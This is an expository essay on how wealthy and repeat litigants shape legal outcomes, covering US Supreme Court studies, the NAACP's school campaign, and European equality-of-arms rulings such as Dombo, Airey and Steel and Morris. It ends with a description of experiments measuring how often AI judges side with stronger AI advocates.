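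The First Amendment, adopted in 1791, forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Its words have not changed, but the Supreme Court did not strike down a law under it until 1931. For most of American history, governments regulated advertising, labels and company disclosures without much considering the Amendment.

Coates (2015), in *Corporate Speech & the First Amendment*, asked how far businesses had replaced individuals as the beneficiaries of the Amendment. He classified each party in the 423 Supreme Court decisions since 1946 on speech, the press and assembly as a business, an individual or something else, such as a government or a union. He then divided the decisions at *Virginia Pharmacy*, the 1976 case that extended protection to ordinary advertising.

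| | 1946 to 1976 | 1976 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases involving a business | 26% | 34% |
| Cases a year involving a business | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Cases a year involving an individual | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Businesses' success rate | 20% | 55% |
| Individuals' success rate | 41% | 55% |

The kind of business that won also changed. Before 1976, every business that used the Amendment to defeat a law dealt in expression, as newspapers and film distributors do. Afterwards, the winners included companies that spoke only to sell something else. In 2015, for example, a federal appeal court held that regulators could not require two randomised trials before the drinks company POM Wonderful made unqualified health claims.

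Coates found the same growth one level down, in the federal appeal courts, which cannot turn cases away. The number of their decisions citing *Central Hudson*, the 1980 case that set the test for laws on commercial speech, rose from 50 in 1980–84 to 79 in 2010–14. Citations of two other landmark rulings, on illegally obtained evidence and on abortion, fell after an early peak. Companies did not win most of these cases. In the 2014 decisions, they won five of the ten in which they took part.

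Reason's *The New York Times, a Corporation, Worries* objected, in reply to press coverage of Coates's study, that newspapers are corporations too. The objection applies to his overall counts, which class a famous libel case against the *New York Times* as a business case, but he largely answers it by separating expressive businesses from the rest. His claim that "nearly half" of First Amendment challenges now benefit business is less well supported, since businesses took part in only 35 to 40 per cent of recent cases in his own Supreme Court data. He also considers these cases a form of corruption, which is a policy judgment that case counts cannot establish.

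Between 1946 and 1976 businesses lost four cases in five, which looks odd if experienced litigants fight only the cases they expect to win. Coates suggested that businesses gained more from a sustained effort to shift the doctrine than the odds in any one case would justify. A calculation shows why. When a question is open, a defeat can do a company as much harm as a victory does it good. When the law is already against the company, another defeat changes little. Suppose that a new reading would be worth 4,000 to an industry, another defeat would cost it 200, and each case costs 100 to argue. With a probability *p* of winning, a case is worth

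4,000*p* − 200(1 − *p*) − 100,

which is positive whenever *p* is above about 7 per cent. An industry that can afford to keep losing should therefore go on asking for a new reading long after a single litigant would have stopped.

A consumer group, not the industry, won the breakthrough case, *Virginia Pharmacy*. It sued because Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices kept patients from finding the cheapest pharmacy. The Court based its ruling on consumers' interest in learning the prices. Companies then used the precedent against laws that protect consumers. A litigant who wins a general rule cannot control who uses it next, and the parties with the most lawyers are well placed to use it most.

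The other possible explanation for the change is the judges. Powell served on the Court from 1972 to 1987 and wrote the 1978 opinion that gave corporations a right to spend money on referendum campaigns. Coates pointed out that the share of free-speech cases involving business rose during almost exactly the years Powell served. It then levelled off rather than falling, which suggests that the precedents kept their effect after their main supporter had gone. Conservative votes alone do not explain the change, because Justice Rehnquist, who generally favoured business, dissented in all three founding cases.

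### The justices' votes

How a constitution is read can change because new judges hold different views, whoever argues before them. Liptak's *New York Times* report, *Supreme Court Increasingly Favors the Rich, Economists Say*, cited an earlier study in which businesses won 29 per cent of their cases under Chief Justice Warren (1953–69) and 63 per cent under Chief Justice Roberts (since 2005). The specialist bar grew between those periods, but the justices also changed.

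In *Ruling for the Rich*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Prat, Scott Morton and Spitz (2026) examined how individual justices voted in 1,782 cases on economic issues from 1953 to 2022. They labelled the parties "rich" or "poor" according to how likely each was to be wealthy, and counted a vote as pro-rich if the outcome it supported would directly move resources to the party more likely to be wealthy. Examples in NextShark's *Supreme Court ruling more and more for the rich* include votes for employers over employees, corporations over consumers, and private interests over regulators.

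In simplified form, their model is

tendency to vote for the richer side = case effect + justice's leaning,

and the average leanings of the two parties' appointees can drift apart over time. The case effect absorbs whatever all nine justices share, such as a one-sided statute or a poor brief. Suppose that a worker's claim against an employer splits the Court five to four. All nine justices have read the same briefs and heard the same advocates, so a difference in the quality of argument cannot explain why they disagree. An advocate may have aimed the argument at some of them, but the disagreement still depends on what each of them was ready to accept.

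In the 1950s Republican and Democratic appointees were about equally likely to favour the richer side. Prat and colleagues estimate that by 2022 the gap between them was 47 percentage points. Newser's *SCOTUS' Vow to Treat Rich, Poor Equally Is Falling Short* (2026) reports that Republican appointees now favour the richer side in about 70 per cent of cases and Democratic appointees in about 35 per cent, compared with roughly 45 per cent for both in the 1950s. Those figures give a gap of only 35 points. Prat and colleagues' model adjusts for the mix of cases, which may explain the difference.

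Even with the smaller gap, appointments have a large effect. With six Republican and three Democratic appointees, as in 2022, the average justice would side with the richer party 58 per cent of the time. If there were three Republican and six Democratic appointees instead, the figure would be 47 per cent for the same cases and advocates.

The study is limited as evidence about a constitution because it covers economic cases of all kinds, many of which concern statutes. Regulators are not poor, so if votes against them count as pro-rich, some of the trend may reflect distrust of government more than sympathy for wealth. The measure also ignores indirect effects, such as a victory for tenants that leads landlords to raise rents. The paper had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared in January 2026.

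None of these objections removes the gap between justices who sat on the same cases. But that gap does not explain why the Court as a whole might have moved. The case effect would absorb any advantage the richer side's lawyers had with all nine justices, as well as changes in which cases the Court hears. The study therefore offers strong evidence that judges' views matter, but very little about whether advocacy does.

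Appointments are also partly connected to litigation. Powell went from advising the Chamber of Commerce to writing the opinions it wanted, and Lazarus thought President George W. Bush had chosen John Roberts as Chief Justice for his record as an advocate. Wealth can also reach the Court in other ways. Roosevelt Forward mentions reporting by the news organisation ProPublica on undisclosed gifts to justices. Influence of that kind may change how a constitution is read, but not through better argument.

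### Organised outsiders

The best-known change in how the American Constitution is read favoured people with little money or power. In 1896 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution, which promises everyone "the equal protection of the laws", allowed a state to separate black and white people if it gave them equal facilities. In 1954, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, it held that the same words made separate public schools unconstitutional.

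Lawyers for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) had prepared for two decades. They began with law schools and other graduate schools, where few students were involved and many states offered black applicants nothing. In 1936 they won a place for a black applicant at the University of Maryland's law school, but the state did not take the case to the Supreme Court, so the ruling bound no other state. They then won in the Supreme Court against Missouri in 1938 and against Texas and Oklahoma in 1950. Each victory made it harder to claim that a separate education could be equal, but none required the justices to overrule the 1896 decision.

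After the 1950 rulings, the NAACP decided that all its new school cases would attack segregation itself. Until then it had also sued for better buildings, buses and pay. The change illustrates the problem settlement poses for reform groups. A state could have ended many of the earlier cases by spending money on black schools, so the campaign now needed parents who would refuse that offer, often at the risk of their jobs.

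Lazarus described the association's Legal Defense Fund, led by Thurgood Marshall, as a major repeat player whose success before the Court no other organisation matched. It was not the richer side, since it faced state governments. South Carolina lost one of the cases decided with *Brown* by nine votes to none, although its advocate was John W. Davis, who argued about 140 cases before the Court in his career. As late as 2005, only one other lawyer since 1900 had argued more.

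Appointments mattered too. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman had replaced the whole Court since 1937. The justices first heard *Brown* in December 1952, could not agree and ordered a second argument. Chief Justice Vinson, who had doubts about overruling the old precedent, then died, and President Eisenhower appointed Earl Warren, who secured a unanimous ruling. The federal government had also filed a brief against segregation. Nobody can say whether the NAACP's lawyers would have won before the Court of 1930, but without them the Court of 1954 would have had no carefully chosen series of cases to build on.

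In *The Rights Revolution* (1998), Charles Epp compared the United States, India, Britain and Canada to find out how much such organisation matters. He argued that a written bill of rights and willing judges are not enough to produce a sustained expansion of individual rights in the courts. Rights claims also need what he called a support structure, made up of organisations that pursue rights, lawyers committed to the work, and money to pay for repeated cases. India had a bill of rights, and from the late 1970s some of its judges openly invited claims from the poor, but few organisations could bring case after case, and the expansion remained limited. In Canada, where government money had helped to build such organisations, the number of rights cases was already growing before the country adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982.

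The Indian case counts against the view that judges' preferences explain everything, because the judges were willing and the results were still modest. But the four countries differ in many other ways, and a support structure may grow because lawyers see that judges have become receptive, just as the business bar grew under a friendlier Court.

The NAACP's success and Epp's findings do not refute Galanter, who did not claim that the poor always lose and expected one-shotters to do better by organising. The Legal Defense Fund had most of the advantages of his repeat player: experience, a long view, control over which cases went forward, and more interest in the rule than in any one result. The schoolchildren and their parents remained one-shotters. The campaign also suggests, contrary to Lempert's doubts about repetition without wealth, that a party of modest means can litigate for precedent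 if someone pays for the lawyers and the opponent's wealth does not buy a better case.

It also bears out Galanter's warning that a change in legal rules may not change what happens in practice. Ten years after the NAACP won a new reading of the Constitution in *Brown*, only about one black child in a hundred in the states of the former Confederacy attended school with white children.

### Separating advocates from judges

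Judges' private papers are one way to separate the two causes. In a 1979 case about a racial quota in a company's training programme, the union's counsel, Michael Gottesman, devised an argument about voluntary action to win Justice Stewart's vote. Lazarus reported that the justices' papers, opened later, show that it worked. But the case concerned a statute, not a constitution, and Gottesman's side would have won without Stewart's vote, by four to three instead of five to two. Few constitutional cases have such a clear record, and a justice who cites a brief may only be borrowing reasons for a conclusion already reached.

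Researchers can also compare kinds of case. Feldman summarised work by Andrea McAtee and Kevin McGuire, who found that justices follow their convictions in highly publicised cases, while skilled advocates can change votes in less prominent ones. If that holds for constitutional law, wealthy litigants are more likely to have changed the limits on punitive damages than the law on abortion. Their influence would also be harder to notice, because those cases get less publicity.

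Studying a period when the Court's membership did not change, such as 1994 to 2005, removes the effect of appointments, but not the effect of judges changing their minds for their own reasons or being bound by precedents they have set. The decisive comparison would put the same constitutional question to the same judges twice, with the advocates swapped and no memory of the first hearing. No human court can do that, but an AI interpreter could.

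## What does the European principle of equality of arms guarantee?

The NAACP narrowed the gap between its side and the southern states by raising money and finding lawyers. In Europe a litigant can also complain that the gap itself made the trial unfair. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, entitles everyone to a "fair and public hearing" when a court decides their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which interprets the Convention, treats equality of arms as part of a fair hearing.

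People who have gone through their own country's courts can bring a complaint against the state to the Strasbourg Court. Their opponent in the original lawsuit is not a party. If the Court finds a breach, it can order the state to pay the complainant, but it cannot reverse the national judgment as an appeal court could.

### The test

The Court first discussed the principle in *Neumeister v. Austria* (1968). Fritz Neumeister was in custody awaiting trial for fraud, and the Austrian courts had considered his requests for release after hearing the prosecutor but not him or his lawyer. The Court was inclined to think that this violated equality of arms, which it accepted as part of a fair trial. But it held that the principle did not apply to requests for release, so Neumeister lost on this point.

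The European Court of Human Rights later extended the principle to civil disputes. In *Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993), it held that each party must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case, including its evidence, under conditions that do not place it at a "substantial disadvantage" to its opponent. The Court still uses this definition, and its *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) repeats it. Court staff prepare the guide as a summary of the case law, and it does not bind the judges.

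The words "reasonable" and "substantial" allow a good deal of inequality. In *Ali Riza v. Switzerland* (2021), one side had more time in practice than the other to prepare its reply, but the Court found no breach because the case was fairly simple and the complainant had already had many opportunities to make his argument. The Court also considers the proceedings as a whole, so a safeguard at one stage can make up for a restriction at another.

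A fair hearing also includes the right to adversarial proceedings, which means that each party can see and answer everything that anyone submits to influence the court. Suppose a ministry sends a judge a memorandum about a dispute between a landlord and a tenant. If the judge shows it only to the landlord, the tenant can complain under both principles. If the judge shows it to neither party, they are on an equal footing, but each has lost the chance to answer it. The Court found a breach of the right to adversarial proceedings for this reason in *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), where a lower court had sent comments to the court hearing the appeal and neither party had received them.

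The right to answer can also protect a party when a judge raises a new point. In *Ben Amamou v. Italy* (2023), a man hurt in a traffic accident had sued an insurance company. Italy's highest court rejected his claim for failing a legal test that neither the lower courts nor his opponent had mentioned, and the European Court of Human Rights held that this had unfairly taken him by surprise.

A party may receive every document and still be unable to answer because it cannot afford an expert or a lawyer. The right to adversarial proceedings gives such a party little help, so its complaint is about equality of arms.

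### Two people at a meeting

Dombo was a Dutch holding company that a Mr van Reijendam managed and, it seems, owned. It claimed that in December 1980 its bank had agreed orally to raise its overdraft limit from 500,000 to 2.1 million guilders, and had frozen its accounts the following month. The bank denied both. Dombo sued and had to prove the agreement. According to the Strasbourg judgment, only van Reijendam and the manager of the bank's local branch, a Mr van W., had been present when the two sides supposedly reached it.

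Under Dutch law at the time, nobody could be a witness in their own case. For companies, the courts extended this to anyone they identified with the company, such as its managing director. Van Reijendam was therefore barred, but the branch manager could testify because he was only an employee. Before the hearing, Dombo produced papers showing that it had dismissed van Reijendam. The Dutch judge decided that the dismissal was a sham meant to let him testify, and refused to hear him. A month later the judge heard the branch manager, over Dombo's objection. The appeal court concluded that Dombo had not proved the agreement.

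The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 6 by five votes to four. The two men had negotiated on an equal footing, each with power to act for his side, and the majority found it difficult to see why only one should be allowed to give evidence.

The Dutch rule was formally the same for both sides but affected them differently. A bank does business through employees, whom the rule did not cover, while an individual, or a company that is really one person, does business in person. Dutch legislators had noticed this. The drafting history of a reform that took effect in 1988 describes a case in which an individual may not testify, but the opposing organisation can call "third parties" whose closeness to it makes them just as doubtful as witnesses. Being able to call its own staff is an advantage an organisation has even the first time it goes to court.

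Judge Martens, joined by Judge Pettiti, dissented. Courts across Europe had once followed the rule against testifying in one's own case, and several countries, including France and Italy, still did. Since the Dutch courts had merely applied the rule, he argued, the majority was condemning the rule itself while claiming not to. He also thought Dombo had a fair chance. It had called six witnesses and filed many documents, and Dutch judges were free to discount the branch manager's evidence because he worked for the bank. In his view, Dombo lost mainly because nobody had put such an important agreement in writing.

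Martens also worried that people might take the test's phrase "substantial disadvantage" to require courts to adjust their rules until both sides have the same chance of success. In civil cases, he wrote, equality of arms "can only have a formal meaning", meaning an equal opportunity to bring the case to court and to present arguments and evidence. Judges Bernhardt and Pekkanen agreed that Dombo had equal opportunities.

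The majority did not promise equal chances either. It refused Dombo compensation for losing the lawsuit, because van Reijendam's testimony might only have produced two contradictory statements, and it was not for the Strasbourg court to decide which was true. The dissenters asked whether the procedure gave both sides the same opportunities on paper, while the majority asked how it had affected one side's ability to prove its case. Courts that follow the majority's approach will eventually have to consider money.

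### Evidence, privileged opponents and new laws

A court can treat the two sides' evidence differently without breaching equality of arms. In *Ankerl v. Switzerland* (1996), one party's witness gave evidence under oath and the other's did not, but the Court found that this had made no difference to the result. In *Test-Achats v. Belgium* (2022), a Belgian appeal court had appointed an expert who chaired a university institute, and the institute had entered into a partnership with the opponent of Test-Achats, a consumer association. The appeal court refused to exclude the expert's report, which had a decisive effect on the case. The Court found a breach even though Test-Achats had been able to criticise the report in the Belgian proceedings.

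A company that funds research in its own field can build this kind of relationship long before any lawsuit, so the case concerns something close to the familiarity that Galanter described. But the Court did not require experts to be as independent as judges. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, a court may even rely on experts who work for one of the parties, provided that the other side's doubts about their neutrality are not objectively justified.

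The opponent may instead have a privileged role at the hearing. In *Martinie v. France* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach in proceedings before the Court of Audit, which judges officials who handle public money. State Counsel, who represented the public interest there, attended the hearing, knew the reporting judge's view of the case in advance, and could give an opinion that the official had no chance to contradict. The official did not have the same access, and the public could not see the imbalance because the hearing was closed.

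Prosecutors and similar officials may have some privileges because they act for the public. In *Guigue and SGEN-CFDT v. France* (2004), the Court accepted that a private party could have less time to appeal than the prosecutor. But in *Stankiewicz v. Poland* (2006), it objected when people who had won a civil case brought by Polish prosecutors had to pay their own legal costs.

Unlike a company, a state can also change the law while its own case is pending. In 1972, Greece's military dictatorship contracted with the businessman Stratis Andreadis and his company, Stran Greek Refineries, to build an oil refinery near Athens. The later democratic government ended the contract, and in 1984 arbitrators awarded the company about 16 million dollars, plus smaller sums in other currencies. The state challenged the award and lost at two levels of the Greek courts. Before the highest court could rule,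 the Greek parliament passed a law in 1987 that declared awards of this kind void, and the state won.

In *Stran Greek Refineries and Stratis Andreadis v. Greece* (1994), the Strasbourg Court held unanimously that the trial had been unfair. Article 6 does not allow a legislature to interfere in the administration of justice to influence the outcome of a dispute, at least where the state is a party to it. The ruling limits the most direct use of the power Kritzer identified, a government's ability to write the rules for its own litigation. It does not stop a government from passing rules in its own favour before anyone has sued.

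### When one side cannot pay

The Convention gives people charged with crimes who cannot afford a lawyer a right to free legal help when the interests of justice require it. It contains no equivalent right for civil cases. In *Airey v. Ireland* (1979), the Court first had to decide what follows from that omission.

Johanna Airey, a mother of four who had left school to work as a shop assistant, wanted a legal separation from her husband, whom a court had convicted of assaulting her. Ireland did not allow divorce, and only the High Court could order a separation. A petitioner with a lawyer paid roughly £500 to £700 for an uncontested case and £800 to £1,200 for a contested one. Mrs Airey took home £39.99 a week in December 1978, so a contested case would have cost her 20 to 30 weeks' pay. No solicitor would act for her, and Ireland had no civil legal aid.

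The Irish government replied that she was free to present the case herself. The Court answered that the Convention guarantees rights that are "practical and effective", and doubted that she could do it. She would have had to prove cruelty through witnesses, and perhaps experts, under a complicated procedure and in a dispute that was painful to her. All 255 people who had sought a separation in Ireland from 1972 to 1978 had used a lawyer. The Court held, by five votes to two, that she had no effective access to a court.

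Judge O'Donoghue dissented because he thought Ireland had placed no obstacle in Mrs Airey's way, since its courts were open to her and the Convention gave no right to legal aid. The majority accepted that there was no general right to legal aid, that many litigants could manage without a lawyer, and that a state could make its procedure simple enough for people to do so. But where a lawyer was indispensable, the state had to provide one or find another solution. The case was about whether Mrs Airey could get into court at all, so the Court did not need to compare her with an opponent, though it remarked that she would certainly be at a disadvantage if her husband had a lawyer and she did not.

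Ireland introduced legal aid for a range of civil matters in 1980, according to *Airey v. Ireland*, the Council of Europe's short account of the case. *The legacy of Airey v Ireland* describes a system that developed in reaction to the ruling, not as part of a wider plan for social welfare, and that still deals mostly with separation and divorce. A state that responds to a judgment may therefore fund the kind of case the judgment concerned and neglect others.

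Two later cases came from Britain, where legal aid was not available for defamation. In both, the person without money was the defendant and had to prove that a damaging statement was true.

In 1995 John McVicar, a journalist with a sociology degree, suggested in a magazine that the sprinter Linford Christie used banned drugs, and Christie sued. McVicar defended himself for most of the case, although a specialist solicitor represented him at hearings just before the trial. He wanted to call an osteopath who had treated Christie. The court had ordered each side to disclose its experts' reports in advance, but McVicar sent only a brief note, wrongly believing that this was enough. Christie's solicitors received a full statement one working hour before the trial began, and the judge excluded the evidence, saying of McVicar that "the fault lies with him". The jury found for Christie by ten votes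 to two. Christie had not asked for damages, but McVicar had to pay the legal costs.

In *McVicar v. the United Kingdom* (2002), the Court found no breach. McVicar had needed to prove one main allegation in a trial of just over two weeks, he was educated and used to this kind of material, and he could have asked his solicitor about anything he did not understand. He misread the rule about experts, which a repeat player's lawyer would not have done. The osteopath had at first been unwilling to give a statement, so a lawyer might not have got the evidence admitted either, but the case shows that the Court will let a litigant suffer some of the consequences of inexperience.

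### Two campaigners against McDonald's

In 2005 the Court decided *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom*. Helen Steel, a part-time bar worker who earned about £65 a week when she had work, and David Morris, an unemployed single father, belonged to a small group called London Greenpeace, which had no connection with Greenpeace International. In 1986 the group began handing out a leaflet that accused McDonald's of destroying rainforest, selling unhealthy food, mistreating animals and exploiting children, among other things. McDonald's hired seven private investigators to attend the group's meetings, and in 1990 it sued five people for libel. Three apologised and the company dropped its claims against them, but Steel and Morris refused to apologise.

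The trial was the longest in English legal history. It took 313 days in court between 1994 and 1996, after 28 preliminary applications. The judge heard 130 witnesses, 59 of them for the two campaigners, and received about 40,000 pages of documents. McDonald's had senior and junior specialist libel barristers and at least one solicitor throughout. The British government put the company's legal spending at over £10 million, while Steel and Morris raised about £40,000 in donations. Lawyers working for free drafted their first pleadings and appeared at five of the preliminary hearings and on three occasions during the trial, but otherwise Steel and Morris represented themselves.

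Lack of money affected the case in small practical ways. A daily transcript of the evidence cost about £750. McDonald's paid for it and at first gave the campaigners free copies, but stopped doing so in 1995 when they would not promise to use them only for the trial. The campaigners then bought transcripts at a reduced rate, three weeks after the testimony, and had too few helpers to take notes in the meantime.

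Inexperience probably harmed them more. In an unrelated housing dispute, Morris had signed a sworn statement that referred to "leaflets we had produced". He said it should have read "allegedly produced", and his solicitor confirmed in a letter that he had asked for the correction. The libel judge admitted the statement. Morris assumed the letter would count too, and learned only after the evidence had closed that it would not. The statement and the investigators' reports became the two main grounds for finding that he had helped to produce the leaflet.

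In 1997 the judge decided that much of the leaflet was false, including its claims about rainforests and starvation. He found that McDonald's did exploit children through its advertising, that it was responsible for cruelty to some of the animals used for its food, and that its British company paid low wages. The Court of Appeal added a finding about the risk of heart disease and reduced the damages to £36,000 against Steel and £40,000 against Morris. McDonald's never tried to collect the damages, which in Steel's case were more than ten years of her pay from bar work.

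The government argued that the campaigners' partial success showed they could manage without a lawyer. It added that both courts had given them great latitude. The trial judge had indeed rephrased their questions to witnesses, and the Court of Appeal had done some legal research for them. The government also objected that taxpayers should not have to pay to put the campaigners on an equal footing with McDonald's.

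The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state does not have to use public money to secure "total equality of arms". Whether it must provide a lawyer depends on how much is at stake for the person, how complicated the law and procedure are, and how well the person can manage without one. In this case the sums were large for people with so little, and they had not chosen to go to court. The trial was also on a far larger scale than McVicar's. Neither occasional help from volunteers nor a patient judge could replace "competent and sustained representation" by a lawyer who knew the case and the law of libel. The Court found a breach of Article 6. It also found a breach of the right to free expression, partly because the procedure was unfair and partly because the damages were disproportionate.

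| | Mrs Airey | Mr McVicar | Ms Steel and Mr Morris |
|---|---|---|---|
| At stake | Separation from a husband convicted of assaulting her | Legal costs and a ban on repeating the claim | Damages of £36,000 and £40,000 |
| To be proved | Cruelty | One main allegation | Many allegations, some scientific |
| Length of trial | None took place | Just over two weeks | 313 days |
| Professional help | None | Specialist solicitor for part of the case | Volunteers, occasionally |
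| Breach of Article 6? | Yes | No | Yes |

Equality of arms therefore requires that each party can put its case effectively, not that both have equal resources. Suppose Steel and Morris had had one competent libel lawyer throughout, with a budget of £500,000. McDonald's would still have outspent them twenty to one and could have had several people working on every witness. Going by the Court's reasons, the trial would probably have been fair.

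There is some doubt about this, because the test compares the two sides and the Court also mentioned the disparity between their legal teams. On a strict reading, a large enough gap might count as a substantial disadvantage even for a party with a decent lawyer. But the Court linked the disparity to the demands of this "exceptionally demanding case", and none of the three judgments finds a breach where a competent lawyer represented the weaker side throughout. Szmer and colleagues found that larger legal teams did better in the US and Canadian appeal courts they studied, where most litigants had lawyers. The principle does not correct advantages of that size, because the weaker side still has the minimum it guarantees.

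The remedy is limited as well. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that reports on media law, records that the Court ordered the United Kingdom to pay the two campaigners €35,000 for non-financial harm and €47,311 for their costs in Strasbourg. The English judgments stood, including the Court of Appeal's ruling that a company could win a libel case without proving that it had lost money. That precedent helped later companies that sued their critics. In Galanter's terms, McDonald's had a rule gain from a trial that the Strasbourg court found unfair. Companies had to show serious financial loss only after Parliament passed the Defamation Act 2013.

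### Stronger parties in European Union law

The European Union has its own version of the right in Article 47 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies when a court is dealing with EU law. The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which is separate from the Strasbourg Court, defines equality of arms in almost the same way. Unlike the Convention, Article 47 expressly provides for legal aid in civil cases when people need it for effective access to justice.

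In *Otis* (C-199/11), decided in 2012, the powerful party was the EU. The European Commission had fined several lift manufacturers in 2007 for running a cartel. It then sued them in Brussels on the EU's behalf, claiming that the cartel had made the EU overpay for lifts in its buildings. The Commission's decision on the cartel bound the Belgian court. The manufacturers objected that their opponent had already decided part of the case against them, using investigative powers that no ordinary claimant has.

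The Court of Justice found no breach. The manufacturers could challenge the Commission's decision before the EU's own courts, and the Belgian judge still had to determine whether the cartel had caused a loss. The Commission also could not use confidential information from its investigation in the lawsuit. The judges looked for safeguards that would make up for the Commission's advantage, much as the Strasbourg court does. But the manufacturers still had to fight their main contest in another court, where the Commission was defending its own findings.

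*Sánchez Morcillo* (C-169/14), decided in 2014, concerned a couple in Spain whose bank was enforcing a mortgage on their home. Spanish law allowed them to object that a term of the loan was unfair. The bank could appeal if the judge agreed with them and stopped the enforcement, but they could not appeal if the judge disagreed. The Court of Justice held that the EU's rules on unfair terms in consumer contracts, read together with Article 47, did not allow the law to put consumers in a weaker position than the bank in this way. It did not hold that consumers must always have an appeal. Spain gave borrowers a right of appeal later that year.

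The one-sided right of appeal would have affected precedents as well as individual homes. Whoever decides which cases go further influences the precedents, as the worked example of the firm that fights only its best cases showed. Under the Spanish rule, higher courts could consider unfair terms in these proceedings only when a bank had lost and appealed. A bank could let a defeat stand if the facts were bad for it, and a borrower could not appeal when a judge had been too lenient with a bank. The Court of Justice based its ruling on the couple's position, not on the development of the law, but the change also ended the banks' sole control over which cases were appealed.

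The Strasbourg Court recently addressed another way a strong party can control where a dispute is heard. Caster Semenya, a South African runner, had objected to rules that required her to lower her testosterone level to compete. Under the sport's rules she had to take her case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, whose awards the Swiss courts review only on narrow grounds. In *Semenya v. Switzerland* (2025), the Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, found a breach of Article 6. It reasoned that the Swiss court should have examined her case more rigorously because athletes have no real choice about this arbitration and the bodies that run a sport have great power over them. The ruling rests on the general right to a fair hearing and not on equality of arms by name. Like the sports bodies, companies choose the forum for everyone when they put arbitration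 clauses in their standard contracts, but it is uncertain whether the Court would treat an ordinary consumer contract the same way.

### What the principle leaves to the stronger party

The cases deal with what happens in a courtroom, and most of the nine advantages that Galanter listed arise somewhere else.

| Repeat player's advantage | Does equality of arms limit it? |
|---|---|
| Foresight before a dispute arises | Rarely. Both sides must be able to present their evidence, but a court need not make up for records that one of them never kept |
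| Cheaper expertise | Only if the other side cannot present its case effectively |
| Familiarity with people who run the courts | In part. It covers experts with ties to a party and officials with special access, but not a clerk who trusts a regular customer more |
| Reputation in bargaining | No |
| Playing the odds | No |
| Lobbying for better rules | Only where a state changes the law to win its own pending case |
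| Playing for rules in court | Hardly. It can rule out an appeal open to one side only, but parties still choose what to settle |
| Knowing which rules matter in practice | No |
| Putting favourable rules into practice | No, although another part of Article 6 obliges states to carry out final judgments |

Dombo's case shows that equality of arms does little to offset a bank's advantage in foresight. Even if the Dutch judges had heard van Reijendam, they would still have wondered why such a large loan was not in writing. A bank knows from experience what a court will look for, and when it makes the loan, it can decide what to put in writing.

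Equality of arms also does not cover advantages in bargaining, because a case that settles has no hearing for anyone to call unfair. McDonald's had also threatened a Nottingham group called Veggies over the same leaflet, and settled when the group rewrote the part about rainforests and toned down a heading about torture and murder. The three Londoners who apologised may have been sorry, or may have been put off by what a trial would involve. The European Court of Human Rights recognised that Steel and Morris had faced the same choice between withdrawing the leaflet and proving every allegation without legal aid, but only those two could complain of an unfair trial, because they had gone through with one.

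## Does an AI judge side with the stronger AI advocate?

Equality of arms does not stop the richer side from hiring a better advocate. How much this helps depends on how strongly the choice of advocates affects the judge's decision. Researchers can measure this effect directly with an AI judge because, unlike a human court, it can hear the same case hundreds of times with different advocates.

The AI systems that researchers have tested are language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. The same model can argue or judge, depending on its prompt, the written instruction a researcher gives it. One prompt can describe a dispute and ask for the strongest argument for the tenant, and another can set out the dispute and both sides' arguments and ask who should win. The model keeps no memory of earlier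 runs unless someone supplies it, so the researcher can replace one argument, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changes.

### Fifteen cases that divided human judges

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, ran this kind of test with legal cases. A competent judge should get an easy case right whoever argues it, so they chose questions without an agreed answer, using appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. They took five each from the US federal appeal courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. A language model condensed the judgments in each case into three paragraphs of facts and two on the arguments the real lawyers had made.

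The AI advocates were GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. Suttle and Lillis picked them because early tests suggested that some were more persuasive than others. The models were told to stay honest and faithful to the facts, and they wrote arguments of up to 300 words. For each side of each case, each model wrote five arguments from the facts alone and five more after seeing the real lawyers' arguments, for a total of 300 arguments per model and 1,200 in all.

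For each contest, the researchers randomly drew a case and then one argument for each side, always from two different advocate models. They asked the AI judge to decide as a court in the case's country would. They tested 20 judge set-ups, ranging from large commercial models to small ones that anyone can download. Most models appeared twice, once with more room to reason in writing before answering and once with less or none. All 20 set-ups judged the same contests, for 24,000 trials in total. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before the follow-up experiments, so those used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

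### Measuring persuadability

Chance decided which advocate got which side, so the strong and weak cases even out over many contests. A judge that paid no attention to the advocates would find for each of them about half the time. Persuadability is the distance from that even split. If two advocates meet *n* times before a judge, and one wins *A* contests and the other *B*, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

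|*A* − *B*| / 2*n*.

Suppose one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests and the other wins 25. The score is the difference, 50, divided by twice the number of contests, 200, which gives 0.25. Scores run from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one of them always wins. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the better advocate's win rate, here 75 per cent. Suttle and Lillis calculated a judge's overall score by averaging the scores from all six pairings of the four advocates.

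Doubling the score shows how many contests the advocates decided. Suppose that in a share *s* of contests the better advocate wins whatever the merits, and that the merits decide the rest. The better advocate has the better case in half of those, so it wins

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.5 + *s*/2

of all its contests. A score of 0.25 therefore means that *s* is 0.5, so the choice of advocate settled half the contests.

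All 20 judge set-ups favoured the stronger advocates to some degree. Average scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won about 58 to 70 per cent of the time. The widest gap was usually between GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, and GPT-4o, the weakest. The strongest beat the weakest in 63 per cent of contests before one judge and in just over 90 per cent before another. By the calculation above, the choice of advocate decided about a quarter of those contests before the first judge and about four-fifths before the second.

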